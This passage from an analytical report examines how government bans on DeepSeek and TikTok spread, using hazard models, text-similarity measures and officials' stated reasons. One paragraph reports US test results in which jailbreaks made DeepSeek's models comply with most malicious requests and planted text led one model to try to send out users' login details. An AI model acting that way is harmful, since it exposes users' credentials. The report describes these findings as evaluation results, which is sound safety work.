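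| Learning | Share of the state's population living where the restriction already applied | 3.20 | 2.47 |
| Competition | Population of cities within ten miles without the restriction, divided by the city's own | −0.032 | −0.025 |
| Imitation (emulation) | Whether the nearest larger city in the state had the restriction | 0.456 | 0.243 |
| Coercion | Whether the state had a similar law | −0.345 | −0.422 |
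| Coercion | Whether state law barred cities from acting | −2.75 | −2.74 |

The competition measure reflects a fear that a restriction would send smokers to restaurants in the next town. If neither has a restriction, a small town beside a city five times its size scores 5.0, and the city scores 0.2. A city's imitation score depends on the nearest larger city, which for Oakland is San Francisco. The model also included each city's size, income, education and form of government, its state's smoking rate and tobacco lobby, and a separate baseline for each year.

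When Shipan and Volden tested each mechanism separately, a city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if its nearest larger neighbour had one. When they put all four mechanisms in one model, the imitation coefficient fell by more than half, to 0.456, mainly because the learning measure accounted for much of the same variation. That coefficient still means about 58% higher odds of adoption. A study that tests only one mechanism can therefore overstate its effect considerably.

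Shipan and Volden expected imitation to fade quickly, because a city that only wants to look like a leader will copy that leader soon or turn to something else. They expected learning and competition to last longer, because evidence about a policy's results takes time to appear and stays useful, and a neighbour without a smoking ban keeps drawing customers until it adopts one. Consistent with this, the imitation coefficient fell by nearly half in the lagged model, while the coefficients for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

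This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The imitation coefficient fell by 0.21, but the two estimates have standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.155 and 0.175, so the fall could easily be chance. The learning coefficient fell by more, 0.73, which is also larger than its standard errors, so the case that imitation fades faster depends on comparing percentages.

The effects depended on city size. A larger neighbour's restriction raised a city's odds of adopting one by 59% if it had 50,000 people and by 34% if it had 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million. The effect of competition disappeared at about 147,000 people. The effect of learning grew with city size, which Shipan and Volden attribute to the larger and more professional governments of big cities. If countries behave like cities, small states should be the most likely to copy a ban without examining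 it.

The coercion result is harder to apply to bans on AI apps. American states can overrule their cities, and a state law made a local one less necessary or legally pointless. Alliance pressure should instead make a ban more likely.

Shipan and Volden's measure of learning is also open to doubt. They had no city-level data on whether the restrictions worked, so they measured cities' opportunity to learn instead. They argued that this was reasonable because cities seldom repealed the restrictions and health researchers had found them effective. Maggetti and Gilardi later argued that a valid measure of learning must include information about a policy's success. A count of earlier adopters could equally reflect emulation, a growing sense that every respectable city has such a rule.

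Maggetti and Gilardi found this confusion throughout the field when they reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012. Researchers had used geographic proximity to measure learning in ten cases, emulation in eleven and competition in three. They had also used similarity between governments to measure all three, most often competition. Only 18 of the 47 attempts to measure learning included any measure of success. Maggetti and Gilardi conclude that a model with weights like those above can reliably show that governments influence one another, but can show only crudely how they do so. They recommend measuring one mechanism well over measuring several badly.

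### The weekly hazard of a DeepSeek ban

The calculation for DeepSeek starts with a list of governments compiled by Reuters, which was not trying to support a theory of how bans spread. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) reprints the list of eleven governments that had taken some action concerning DeepSeek. The calculation excludes the United States, which has no clear date of adoption because its agencies banned the app one by one over eighteen months. The other ten are Australia, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, India, Italy, the Netherlands, Russia, South Korea and Taiwan.

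Only device bans count here, so India's advice on AI tools and Italy's market block are excluded. South Korea's ministries acted separately but in the same week, according to Al Jazeera's *Which countries have banned DeepSeek and why?*, so their bans can share a date. The observation period runs from 27 January 2025, the day DeepSeek's success shook the stock market, to early January 2026, when the list appeared. The hazard for each week is the number of new bans divided by the number of governments still at risk of imposing one.

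| Period | Governments at risk | New bans | Weekly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 2 February 2025 | 10 | 1 (Taiwan) | 10% |
| 3 to 9 February | 9 | 3 (Australia, Netherlands, South Korea) | 33% |
| 10 February to 6 July (21 weeks) | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 to 13 July | 6 | 1 (Czech Republic) | 17% |
| 14 July 2025 to 4 January 2026 (25 weeks) | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The hazard, or the weekly rate at which governments still at risk adopted a ban, peaked in the second week and then fell to zero for five months. There were four bans in the first 19 government-weeks (one government at risk for one week) and one in the remaining 257, so the average weekly hazard fell from 21% to 0.4%.

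The exact percentages depend on which governments are counted and how each ban is dated. The Reuters list leaves out governments that took no action. Adding thirty of them would cut the peak from 3 in 9 to 3 in 39, or about 8%. Dating the Dutch ban from a spokesperson's statement in late July would instead cut it to 2 in 9. Neither change would move the peak out of early February.

If every government pays equal attention to every other, the hazard model cannot separate influence from shocks that affect all governments at once. In any given week, all the governments still at risk have the same exposure, S_t, so the model becomes a_t + b·x_i + c·S_t. Raising c by 1 and lowering each week's a_t by S_t leaves every predicted hazard unchanged. A strong shock in early February with no influence therefore fits the data as well as a weaker shock with strong influence. More data of the same kind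 would not help, because changes in a_t could still offset any change in c.

A researcher could avoid this problem by assuming that the baseline was the same every week. A positive c would then mean that the hazard rises as bans accumulate. Only Taiwan had a ban at the start of the second week, and four governments had one at the start of the third, so the hazard should have been higher in the third week than in the second. Instead, it was zero from the third week until July. A positive c is therefore possible only if the baseline fell after early February, but if the baseline is allowed to change, c can again take almost any value.

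Unequal weights can in principle separate the two terms, because governments at risk in the same week then have different exposure. But most weeks provide no information about c, because when nobody adopts a ban, the model can fit that week perfectly with an extremely low a_t, whatever the value of c. The first week provides none either, since none of the ten governments had a ban before it. That leaves the second week and the week of the Czech ban, which involved a single government.

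In the second week, nine governments could still ban DeepSeek and only Taiwan already had. If governments follow others in their region, Taiwan's ban would have made Australia, India and South Korea more likely to act. Two of those three banned DeepSeek, compared with one of the other six. This is only weak evidence of regional influence, because if the three bans had fallen at random among the nine governments, at least two would have been in Taiwan's region 23% of the time.

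A military alliance with the United States could also explain the bans. Seven of the nine are American treaty allies, including all three that issued bans. Three picked at random from the nine would all be allies 42% of the time. Both hypotheses fit the week's bans, but chance could easily produce a fit as good as either.

Shipan and Volden's idea about timing does not separate imitation from a shock either. They would expect imitation to produce a spike that fades within two weeks, but the effect of a shock also fades once it drops out of the news. The timing does make it unlikely that governments learned from the results of earlier bans, because nobody could have known by early February whether Taiwan's ban had prevented any harm. The OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, treated the bans as precautions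 against a plausible future harm. Governments could still have learned from one another's technical findings about the app.

The American states are a larger group with similar powers. StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) lists twelve states that had announced bans by mid-April 2025, ten of them with exact dates. GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek* also names North Carolina, which StateTech omits. Excluding the three states without exact dates, 47 were at risk of adopting a ban when Texas acted on 31 January.

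The states' hazard peaked in the week of 3 March, not in the first two weeks. Nebraska, Tennessee and Arkansas acted that week, bringing the hazard to 3 in 43, or 7%. It had been 2% in the week of the Texas ban, then zero, then 4% in the week of 10 February, when New York and Virginia acted. After the peak, single bans followed in three of the next five weeks.

The dates of the March peak are consistent with states copying their neighbours, since Arkansas borders Tennessee, but many governors had also received the same letter. In it, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood, the two members of Congress behind the federal bill on DeepSeek, urged them to ban it from government equipment. Freifeld (2025), in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, dates the letter to 3 March, two days before Nebraska acted, and StateTech reports that it went to 47 governors.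 In Tennessee there was also a new product. The State of Tennessee's *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025) says the state banned the Chinese AI tool Manus on the day it launched and added DeepSeek to its list of prohibited platforms at the same time.

The letter and the launch both belong in a_t, but a regression on the dates would not have revealed them, so a researcher has to find them in documents. A regression can reveal more about policies that spread over years, such as the exclusion of Huawei from 5G networks.

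### Evidence from texts, pairs and records

When timing can't separate the explanations, researchers may be able to do so by comparing the text of the orders for signs that one government drafted its policy from another's. One simple measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that appear in both of two lists divided by the number that appear in either. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* applied it to the kinds of information requested in governments' AI registers. Its authors, Das and Guha, then shuffled the adoption dates among the registers to see what chance alone would produce. Registers adopted around the same time were not significantly more alike.

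The same measure works on lists of banned apps. According to Government Technology's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?*, Texas banned six apps: DeepSeek, RedNote, Lemon8 and three investment apps. Arkansas acted five weeks later, and StateTech lists its banned apps as DeepSeek, RedNote and Lemon8. All three are on the Texas list, so the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Tennessee banned DeepSeek and Manus. Its list and Texas's contain seven different apps and share only DeepSeek, so the similarity is 1/7, or 0.14.

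Arkansas may have worked from the Texas list, but RedNote was an obvious target that winter as an alternative to TikTok, so two governors could have named it without knowing of each other's orders. A shared peculiarity is much better evidence of copying than a shared sensible choice, and a shared mistake is better still. Gilardi reports a case that Sharman found in tax law. Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that its law referred to the Mexican constitution. It also blacklisted itself, because Mexico's list had included Venezuela.

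Directed-pair analysis, also called the dyadic approach, treats each pair of governments as an observation, with one as the possible sender of a policy and the other as its possible receiver. The ten governments in the DeepSeek calculation make 90 such pairs, because Germany to France and France to Germany count separately. The researcher records whether the receiver in each pair moved towards the sender's policy, then tests whether this was more likely when the sender's policy had done well or when the two governments had something in common.

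The approach came from research on trade and war, and Volden adapted it to American states in a study of children's health insurance. According to Maggetti and Gilardi's summary, states were more likely to imitate programmes that had insured more children while keeping costs low. This is direct evidence of learning, because the measure includes success. In an earlier study, Gilardi found that politicians were sometimes more likely to copy a policy if it had helped its sponsors win re-election.

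Comparing governments in pairs adds no information beyond the decisions themselves. When the Czech government banned DeepSeek in July, it moved towards the policy of four governments on the list at once, so a pair analysis records four moves for one decision. The ninety pairs also come from only ten governments. A measure of success for DeepSeek bans is hard to imagine too, since a leak that didn't happen leaves no record.

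In process tracing, the researcher uses memos, minutes, drafts and interviews to reconstruct how one decision was made. The researcher looks for a "smoking gun", such as a briefing note that recommends a ban because an ally has asked for one. The same records can also rule out an explanation. Weyland, whose work Gilardi describes, studied the wave of pension reform in Latin America, which many people attributed to pressure from the World Bank. Even weak countries that depended on international loans had departed from the bank's recommendations on important points, so Weyland concluded that pressure could not explain the wave.

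Interviews can also mislead, because officials may cite a foreign example as an excuse. After President Obama postponed a meeting with the Dalai Lama until after a trip to China, some foreign governments pointed to the delay when they wanted to avoid their own meetings with the Dalai Lama, according to an envoy of his whom Gilardi quotes. Their refusals came after the American delay and cited it, but some of these governments might have refused anyway. To establish influence, a researcher would need to know what they had planned before the American decision.

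### What to look for in the DeepSeek cases

The content of the orders can help researchers tell these explanations apart. A government that learned from others' findings would cite them and limit its order to the risks they identified. One that was emulating its peers would be more likely to mention their bans, or to give reasons that do not fit the scope of its order. Under alliance pressure, the order should match what the patron wanted, and may go further than local officials advised. A government acting for domestic reasons might add DeepSeek to a list that a party or agency had been building for years.

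Governments that did not ban DeepSeek are just as important as those that did, but a list of bans leaves them out. France, Germany, India, Italy and Russia heard the news about DeepSeek in the same week as Australia and Taiwan, but none of them had a device ban by January 2026. A common shock alone cannot explain that difference, so it must come from some trait of these governments or some influence that did not reach them. According to Insurance Journal, Vladimir Putin was instructing Russia's biggest bank to work with Chinese researchers on AI while Australia was banning DeepSeek.

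Researchers can also compare products. If governments banned apps only because they send data to China, we would expect bans on other apps that do the same. Jim Coyle of the security company Lookout told Government Technology that millions of apps communicate with servers in China, and questioned why governments had singled out a few famous ones.

Researchers can learn more about why governments banned an app by looking at when they lift their bans. A government that banned the app because of a specific flaw has a reason to lift the ban once the company fixes the flaw, while one that was emulating its peers has little reason to lift its ban until they lift theirs. Researchers can run the hazard model again on repeals, with the governments that have a ban as the group at risk. South Korea's privacy regulator behaved like an authority acting on findings when it let downloads resume once DeepSeek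 had accepted its corrections.

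## The explanation from technical evidence

Officials who restricted DeepSeek mostly said they acted because their security agencies had examined the product and found a real risk. When Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, announced the country's ban, he promised swift action whenever its agencies "identify a national security risk". The Czech prime minister, Petr Fiala, said his government acted after a warning from NÚKIB, the country's cybersecurity agency, according to Associated Press. In Radio Prague International's *Cyber Office warns against using products from Chinese company DeepSeek*, NÚKIB's director, Lukáš Kintr, calls Chinese officials' legal access to users' data "a completely justified reason for concern".

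On this view, the bans came close together because the technical evidence also emerged within a short period. Governments may have reached the same conclusion independently, which would make the evidence a common shock, or they may have learned from one another's assessments. Official documents can help distinguish the two, because officials who judged for themselves would cite researchers or their own tests rather than other governments.

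### What researchers and regulators found

The least disputed finding is that DeepSeek kept users' data on servers in China, which its own privacy policy acknowledged. NÚKIB set out the laws that make this a risk. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work and keep it confidential. Rules from 2021 give technology makers two days to report a security flaw to the industry ministry, which passes it to the Ministry of State Security, and bar them from telling foreigners. China's spy agency could therefore learn of a flaw in a Chinese app before the app's foreign users do.

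Security firms added other findings within about two weeks of DeepSeek's rise. On 29 January 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security company, announced that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's databases without a password. Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz's researchers had found it "within minutes" of starting to look. The database held more than a million lines of records, including users' chats and the secret keys that programs use to log in to DeepSeek's systems. A start-up in any country could have made the same careless mistake.

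The finding that most alarmed American politicians came on 5 February. *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reports that the Canadian company Feroot Security deciphered a heavily disguised script on DeepSeek's web login page and found links to login systems run by China Mobile, the state-owned telephone company. Two academic security experts, Serge Egelman at Berkeley and Joel Reardon at Calgary, confirmed the links. But no one saw any data go to China Mobile during test logins in North America, and no one had examined the phone app. Reardon thought the code was probably active only for some users or some ways of logging in.

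Other researchers found that the iPhone app turned off App Transport Security, an iOS feature that stops apps from sending unencrypted data. NÚKIB later reported that the app also used 3DES, an outdated cipher, and stored its encryption keys in its code, where an attacker can find them. Someone who controls a public Wi-Fi network could exploit such faults to intercept what a user sends.

Other findings concern the model itself. When the American network company Cisco tested DeepSeek's model with harmful prompts, the model blocked none of them. Christakis summarises a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones, published in October 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. The testers used 17 well-known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules. DeepSeek's models complied with 94% to 100% of overtly malicious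 requests, and the American models with 5% to 12%. In another test, malicious text led a later version of R1 to try to send out users' login details in 37% of cases, against an average of 4% for the American models. The testers ran DeepSeek's models on their own machines, not on DeepSeek's servers. Nearly all the device bans came before this comparison.

South Korea's privacy regulator was the first in the world to publish the results of an investigation into DeepSeek, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. It announced on 24 April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling them or asking permission. One of the companies, the cloud provider Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, received users' prompts. The regulator described Volcano Engine as an affiliate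 of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, but a separate legal entity, according to Newsio's *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data to China and the U.S* (2025). DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's service to improve the app's security and user experience, and stopped sending it prompts on 10 April. The regulator told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already sent, Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports.

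The Korean regulator established that data had been sent, whereas Feroot had found only code that could send it. DeepSeek had written in its privacy policy that it collected users' typing patterns, which South Korea's intelligence service and several American states cited as a reason for concern. According to Christakis and Raj, the company told the regulator that it had drafted that sentence before deciding what to collect, and had never gathered such data. If so, officials were citing a badly drafted policy rather than anything the app did.

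### The findings that officials cited

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) cites the database Wiz found and the findings on encryption, harmful prompts and China Mobile, and names the source of three of the four. Youngkin signed the order six days after the China Mobile report.

Oregon's *Blocking Access to DeepSeek AI on State Resources* (Gherezgiher, 2025) also cited data storage in China, unsecured databases and the model's vulnerability to planted instructions. Gherezgiher, the state's chief information security officer, credited "independent security researchers" without naming them.

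Other states reviewed the app before they banned it. North Dakota Information Technology (2025) did its own risk assessment and blocked the app on 10 March. The State of Oklahoma's *Governor Stitt Bans DeepSeek on All State-Owned Devices Due to Security Risks* (2025) describes a review that began on 3 March and led to a ban on 21 March.

Oklahoma's review began on the date of the letter in which Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood urged governors to ban DeepSeek. Their bill in Congress followed the reports about China Mobile, according to Fortune (2025). A Canadian company's finding may therefore have helped start Oklahoma's review through the two congressmen, although Governor Stitt did not mention China Mobile when he announced the ban.

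Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, banned DeepSeek in his own department on 27 February. His memorandum, *Prohibiting the use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence* (Montana Department of Justice, 2025), cites two of the findings and lists other governments' measures.

| Order | Storage in China | China Mobile code | Weak encryption | Exposed database | Model easy to manipulate | Other governments' measures |
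|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 11 February | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oregon, 12 February | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Montana Department of Justice, 27 February | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| North Dakota, 10 March | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Oklahoma, 21 March | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Czech warning, 9 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

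No two of the six gave the same set of reasons, so officials were probably not copying one another's text. They were choosing from a few findings reported in the press, which is consistent with governments reading the same facts separately.

Some officials and agencies overstated what they had read. For the China Mobile report, academics had examined only DeepSeek's website, but Youngkin wrote that the DeepSeek "application" contained the code. Knudsen quoted a news report that hidden code could send users' data "directly to the Chinese government". NÚKIB wrote that data was going to servers of China Mobile and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, "according to available information". The agency's foreign partners may have seen transfers that the academics did not, or the agency may have treated a possibility as a fact.

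In Belgium the assessment clearly came before the ban. Officials identified the risks in an analysis in June, the minister adopted the prohibition on 11 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation’s circular banning use of DeepSeek AI system* (2025). Analysts at the national cybersecurity centre had warned about data protection and the handling of sensitive information, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek use halted across Belgian federal workplaces*. Christakis and Raj wrongly date the ban to February 2025. The correct date makes Belgium's ban, not the Czech one, the last known national ban of 2025.

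The federal parliament had blocked the chatbot on its own network well before then, which may explain the confusion over dates. According to an internal memo quoted in ITdaily's *Federal Parliament says "No" to DeepSeek*, parliament would review the block once there was "more clarity about the dangers". Parliament's staff blocked the chatbot as a precaution, while the government waited for evidence and then took another five months to act.

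In the Netherlands, the evidence came from the country's own privacy regulator, which warned the public about DeepSeek. The digitalisation minister, Zsolt Szabó, then called the app "open to spying" and banned civil servants from using it, according to DutchNews' *DeepSeek banned from civil servants’ computers over spy concerns* (2025).

### Learning from other governments

The Czech warning is the clearest written evidence that one government took account of others. NÚKIB counted ten countries and territories with measures against DeepSeek by 4 April 2025: Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Australia, Canada, Taiwan, South Korea, India and, as a single entry, some American states. The agency argued that such a varied group could not be reacting merely out of shared culture or geography, and must have made an "objective identification and evaluation of the risk". At the end of the warning,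 NÚKIB gave these measures as a further consideration in rating the threat as high. It also thought it almost certain that more countries would act.

NÚKIB learned from other governments in the sense that their choices raised its estimate of the danger. But its argument works only if the ten governments judged the app separately. Suppose a government is twice as likely to restrict a dangerous app as a safe one. Ten independent restrictions then multiply the odds that the app is dangerous by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024. If nine of the governments copied the first, the ten restrictions only double the odds.

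The number of independent security assessments is probably well below the number of governments that acted. India's advice was not specific to DeepSeek, Italy acted over privacy law, and several American states relied on the same few security firms. NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency, did not take this into account, so it may have counted copied decisions as separate evidence, an error known as Galton's problem.

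But the list was probably not decisive. NÚKIB had also tested the Android app and found that attackers could exploit known flaws to show users fake login screens or insert malicious code. The Czech government had removed Huawei's products after a similar warning in 2018, when there was no DeepSeek precedent to follow. The other bans may have made the agency more confident in a decision it would have reached anyway.

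Knudsen's list is weaker evidence of learning. He wrote that Canada, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan had blocked DeepSeek on government devices "due to these security concerns", and that Italy had blocked it nationwide. He cited news reports rather than any government's assessment, and nothing in the memorandum suggests that he had studied the governments' evidence.

Governments can also pass on a finding without adopting a ban. In July 2025 Iceland's public information site, Ísland.is, reported that German authorities had judged DeepSeek's data transfers unlawful and had notified Apple and Google. The notice, *Google and Apple informed that the Smart Application DeepSeek does not meet* (2025), does not announce an Icelandic decision.

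### Bans that rest on ownership

Many officials cited no technical finding. In Nebraska, Governor Jim Pillen banned software "created or owned by affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party", according to StateTech. Alabama's governor, Kay Ivey, objected to DeepSeek and Manus because of their "affiliation with the Chinese government" and how much data they could collect, according to National Law Review's *More States Ban Foreign AI Tools on Government Devices* (2025). Even Youngkin, who listed four findings in his order, mentioned only the Communist Party in his press statement. His order also followed a precedent of his own. The Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans TikTok and WeChat on State Devices* (2022) announced much the same restrictions on two other Chinese companies, and Youngkin wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek warranted "similar restrictions".

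NÚKIB treated ownership itself as evidence, arguing that the laws a company is subject to directly affect how far anyone can trust it. The argument is sound, because no test of an app can show what a government will demand from its maker next year.

But the argument applies to every Chinese company that holds foreigners' data, so a government that accepts it should restrict them all. Pillen nearly did so. In a second warning in September 2025, NÚKIB (2025) extended its concern to products in general that send data to China. A government that restricted only DeepSeek must have had some further reason.

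### The Georgia Tech study of TikTok

In January 2023, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology's Internet Governance Project challenged the evidence behind the TikTok bans. They concluded that TikTok posed no greater risk of surveillance or influence operations than other social media platforms, according to Han, in *TikTok doesn’t pose security threat to US, new academic study says*. They argued that the Chinese government was trying to control ByteDance's services inside China, not its business overseas. The European Commission, Canada, Britain and Australia all banned TikTok from official devices in the three months after the study appeared.

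Governments had contrary assessments of their own. Belgium's National Security Council banned TikTok from federal devices on the advice of the State Security Service and the national cybersecurity centre. Both had pointed out that TikTok collects a great deal of data, often without users' knowledge, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Temporary ban on the TikTok application for civil servants*. That doesn't answer the Georgia Tech researchers, because other social apps do the same. To justify singling out TikTok, an agency would have to show that TikTok is worse than its rivals, or that Chinese access makes the same data more dangerous.

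The challenge is weaker against the DeepSeek bans. The Georgia Tech argument depends on a separation between ByteDance's Chinese and overseas businesses, but foreign users of DeepSeek send their data straight to China. People also tell a chatbot things they would not put in a video. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, told Tau that this information was "highly likely" to matter more for national security than anything people do on TikTok.

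Comparisons between DeepSeek and other chatbots are mixed. Nam Seok, who led the South Korean investigation, said ChatGPT also sends data abroad, and that DeepSeek differed because it did not tell users or get their permission. A company can correct that by changing its notices. The American test results show a wider gap between DeepSeek and other chatbots, but they come from a government that is competing with China in AI.

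### Evidence that agencies cannot publish

No published finding shows Chinese officials reading a foreign user's data. Gottheimer said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data, but the public finding that preceded the bill came from Feroot, which had not observed any data being transferred. Security agencies say they can't publish their best evidence without exposing how they obtained it. NÚKIB said it relied partly on classified information from domestic and foreign partners.

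The reply may well be true, but it would justify any ban equally well, and outsiders cannot check it. NÚKIB and the South Korean regulator also showed that an authority can publish a lot about an app. If secret evidence drove the bans, governments that share the most intelligence should reach similar decisions. Yet within Five Eyes, Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems, Canada only recommended a restriction, and Britain left the choice to individual departments. Either the shared evidence was not strong enough to settle the matter, or the three governments weighed it differently.

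## The explanation from imitation of peers

Governments can see one another's bans but not one another's classified assessments. If they imitate their peers, seeing a ban is enough to make them adopt their own, whatever anyone has found in the app. American governors' bans on TikTok in the winter of 2022–23 are the best-documented case, because the governors published their orders and many of the orders used the same sentences.

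### How South Dakota's order spread

Governor Kristi Noem signed South Dakota's ban on 29 November 2022 and said she hoped other states would follow, according to Gizmodo's *South Dakota Bans TikTok From State Government Phones* (2022). Her office also sent the order to the Republican Governors Association. An official involved in the discussions there told The Washington Post (January 2023, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News) that governors were "very competitive", and that when one state had a good idea, the others wanted to make sure they were doing it too.

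More than a dozen Republican-led states issued similar restrictions within weeks, and at least 28 states had a ban by the time the Post's story appeared. Oklahoma's order was almost identical to Noem's, and Idaho's contained many of the phrases Texas had used a few days earlier. Several governors also got the name of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the panel of federal agencies that was negotiating with TikTok, wrong in the same way.

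The text of the orders supports this explanation. In a letter to the heads of state agencies, Texas governor Greg Abbott (2022) wrote that the FBI's director had recently warned that China's government could control TikTok's algorithm to "perpetrate influence operations". A week later, Idaho governor Brad Little repeated all 26 words of Abbott's sentence in *Executive Order No. 2022-06* (Office of the Idaho Governor, 2022). But Little's order gave the number of American TikTok users as 135 million, the figure in Noem's order, rather than Abbott's 85 million. Little's staff had probably worked from at least two other governors' orders, or from a document that combined them.

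Other governors borrowed more loosely. Abbott ended his letter by promising that "together, we will defend the State of Texas". Five days later, Kay Ivey ended her memorandum with the same promise for Alabama (Quad Cities Daily, *Governor Ivey Bans TikTok On State Devices And Networks*, 2022). Montana's governor also closed with it when he extended his state's ban in May 2023 (Gianforte, *Expanding TikTok prohibition to all social media applications*, 2023). He also paraphrased Ivey's complaint that much of the data TikTok collected had nothing to do with sharing videos.

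The wording crossed party lines too, although Republicans issued all the early bans. Wisconsin's Democratic governor, Tony Evers, signed an order on 11 January 2023 that closely follows one by New Hampshire's Republican governor, Chris Sununu. The Office of the New Hampshire Governor's *An Order Prohibiting Use of Certain Foreign Technologies* (2022) puts TikTok's American users at 94 million and lists five harms that foreign products might cause. Evers's order repeats the figure and lists the same five harms in the same sequence.

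Sununu's staff had in turn drawn on other states. Several of their sentences about TikTok reword Abbott's. The fifth harm they list, the use of algorithms for disinformation campaigns, matches a phrase in a Maryland directive of 6 December, Rogers's *Prohibited Technologies Policy* (2022). Maryland revised the directive in 2024, but the Post quoted the phrase in January 2023, so the phrase was in the original.

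### Shared mistakes and shared arguments

If two governors both argue that Chinese law can force TikTok to hand over data, one may have copied the other, or both may have read about the law, since anyone who looks into TikTok is likely to mention it. A shared mistake, such as the same wrong name for a committee, is better evidence of copying, because there are many ways to get the name wrong and people working separately are unlikely to make the same error.

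Suppose that nine in ten governors writing independently would mention the Chinese law, and that every governor copying another's order would. Finding the law in both orders then raises the odds of copying over independent drafting by a factor of only about 1.1 (1 ÷ 0.9). Now suppose that one independent drafter in a hundred would garble the committee's name in a particular way, while half of those who copied would fail to notice the mistake. Finding it in both orders raises the odds of copying by a factor of 50 (0.5 ÷ 0.01). These numbers are illustrative, but the gap would remain wide with any plausible ones.

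A shared mistake shows that two texts have a common source, but not which governor copied the other. Both might have relied on a news story or a draft from the governors' association that contained the mistake. Editing errors can reveal the direction of copying. Sununu described TikTok as "owned by a Chinese company, ByteDance Ltd." In the Wisconsin order, as printed in Milwaukee Record's *Gov. Evers Signs Executive Order Banning TikTok, Other Technologies from State-Issued Devices*, TikTok is "owned by a ByteDance Ltd." Someone evidently deleted "Chinese company" and forgot to delete the "a". Even without the dates, it is hard to see how New Hampshire's sentence could have come from Wisconsin's.

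### Measuring how alike two texts are

American state legislators often copy bills from other states or from model bills that interest groups write. Researchers trace this copying across thousands of bills, too many to compare by eye, by measuring text similarity.

A simple way to measure the similarity of two texts is to break each into overlapping sequences of a few words and calculate the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, as with the lists of banned apps. For example, "TikTok can harvest large amounts" contains three sequences of three words: "TikTok can harvest", "can harvest large" and "harvest large amounts". The score is 1 if the two texts share every sequence and 0 if they share none.

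This measure is sensitive to small edits, because one new word breaks up to three sequences. Researchers can instead use local alignment, a method biologists developed to find matching stretches in genes and proteins. A program lines up two texts, adds points for each matching word, subtracts points for each word changed, added or removed, and reports the best-scoring passage.

The table uses both measures to compare one sentence from New Hampshire's order, about the data TikTok can harvest from users' devices, with the corresponding sentences in four other orders. Alignment here adds 2 points for each matching word and subtracts 1 for each word that differs or is missing. New Hampshire's sentence has 23 words, so a perfect copy would score 46.

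| Order | Three-word sequences in both | Sequences in either | Jaccard similarity | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 19 | 24 | 0.79 | 45 |
| Arkansas | 10 | 35 | 0.29 | 29 |
| Texas | 5 | 33 | 0.15 | 15 |
| Kansas | 0 | 54 | 0 | 4 |

Wisconsin's sentence differs by one word, "purportedly", which Evers's staff added. In the Office of the Arkansas Governor's *Executive order to protect state information and communications technology*, Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders used the same opening words and rephrased the rest. Abbott's sentence came first, and Sununu's staff seem to have reworded it. The Jaccard score of 0.15 is weak evidence on its own, but the two orders also match elsewhere.

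The Office of the Kansas Governor's *Prohibiting Use of TikTok on State-Owned Devices and Networks* (2023), issued by Governor Laura Kelly, a Democrat, is mostly in her own words. It cites warnings from the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission, and the new federal law. But it came a month after Noem's order, when about nineteen states had already acted. A governor who bans an app because others have, and then has staff write a new order, would also score 0.

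The measures can also produce false matches. Virginia's 2025 DeepSeek order and Idaho's TikTok order share the eight words "by virtue of the authority vested in me". Governors use this phrase in orders on any subject, so researchers remove such standard legal wording before comparing texts, or give more weight to rare phrases.

### The wording of the DeepSeek orders

Governments borrowed much less from each other in their DeepSeek orders. Texas was the first state to act, eleven days before Virginia. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025) and the announcement by the Office of the Governor of Virginia share no run of more than four words, and one of the four-word runs is "the Chinese Communist Party."

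Other officials' statements don't match any better. Kathy Hochul in New York cited foreign surveillance, and Tony Burke in Australia cited risks that security agencies had identified. The governors of Nebraska and Alabama objected to apps with Chinese affiliations, as Abbott had, but that is a common way to describe a company's ties to a government. No one has reported a mistake shared by several DeepSeek orders that is comparable to the garbled committee name.

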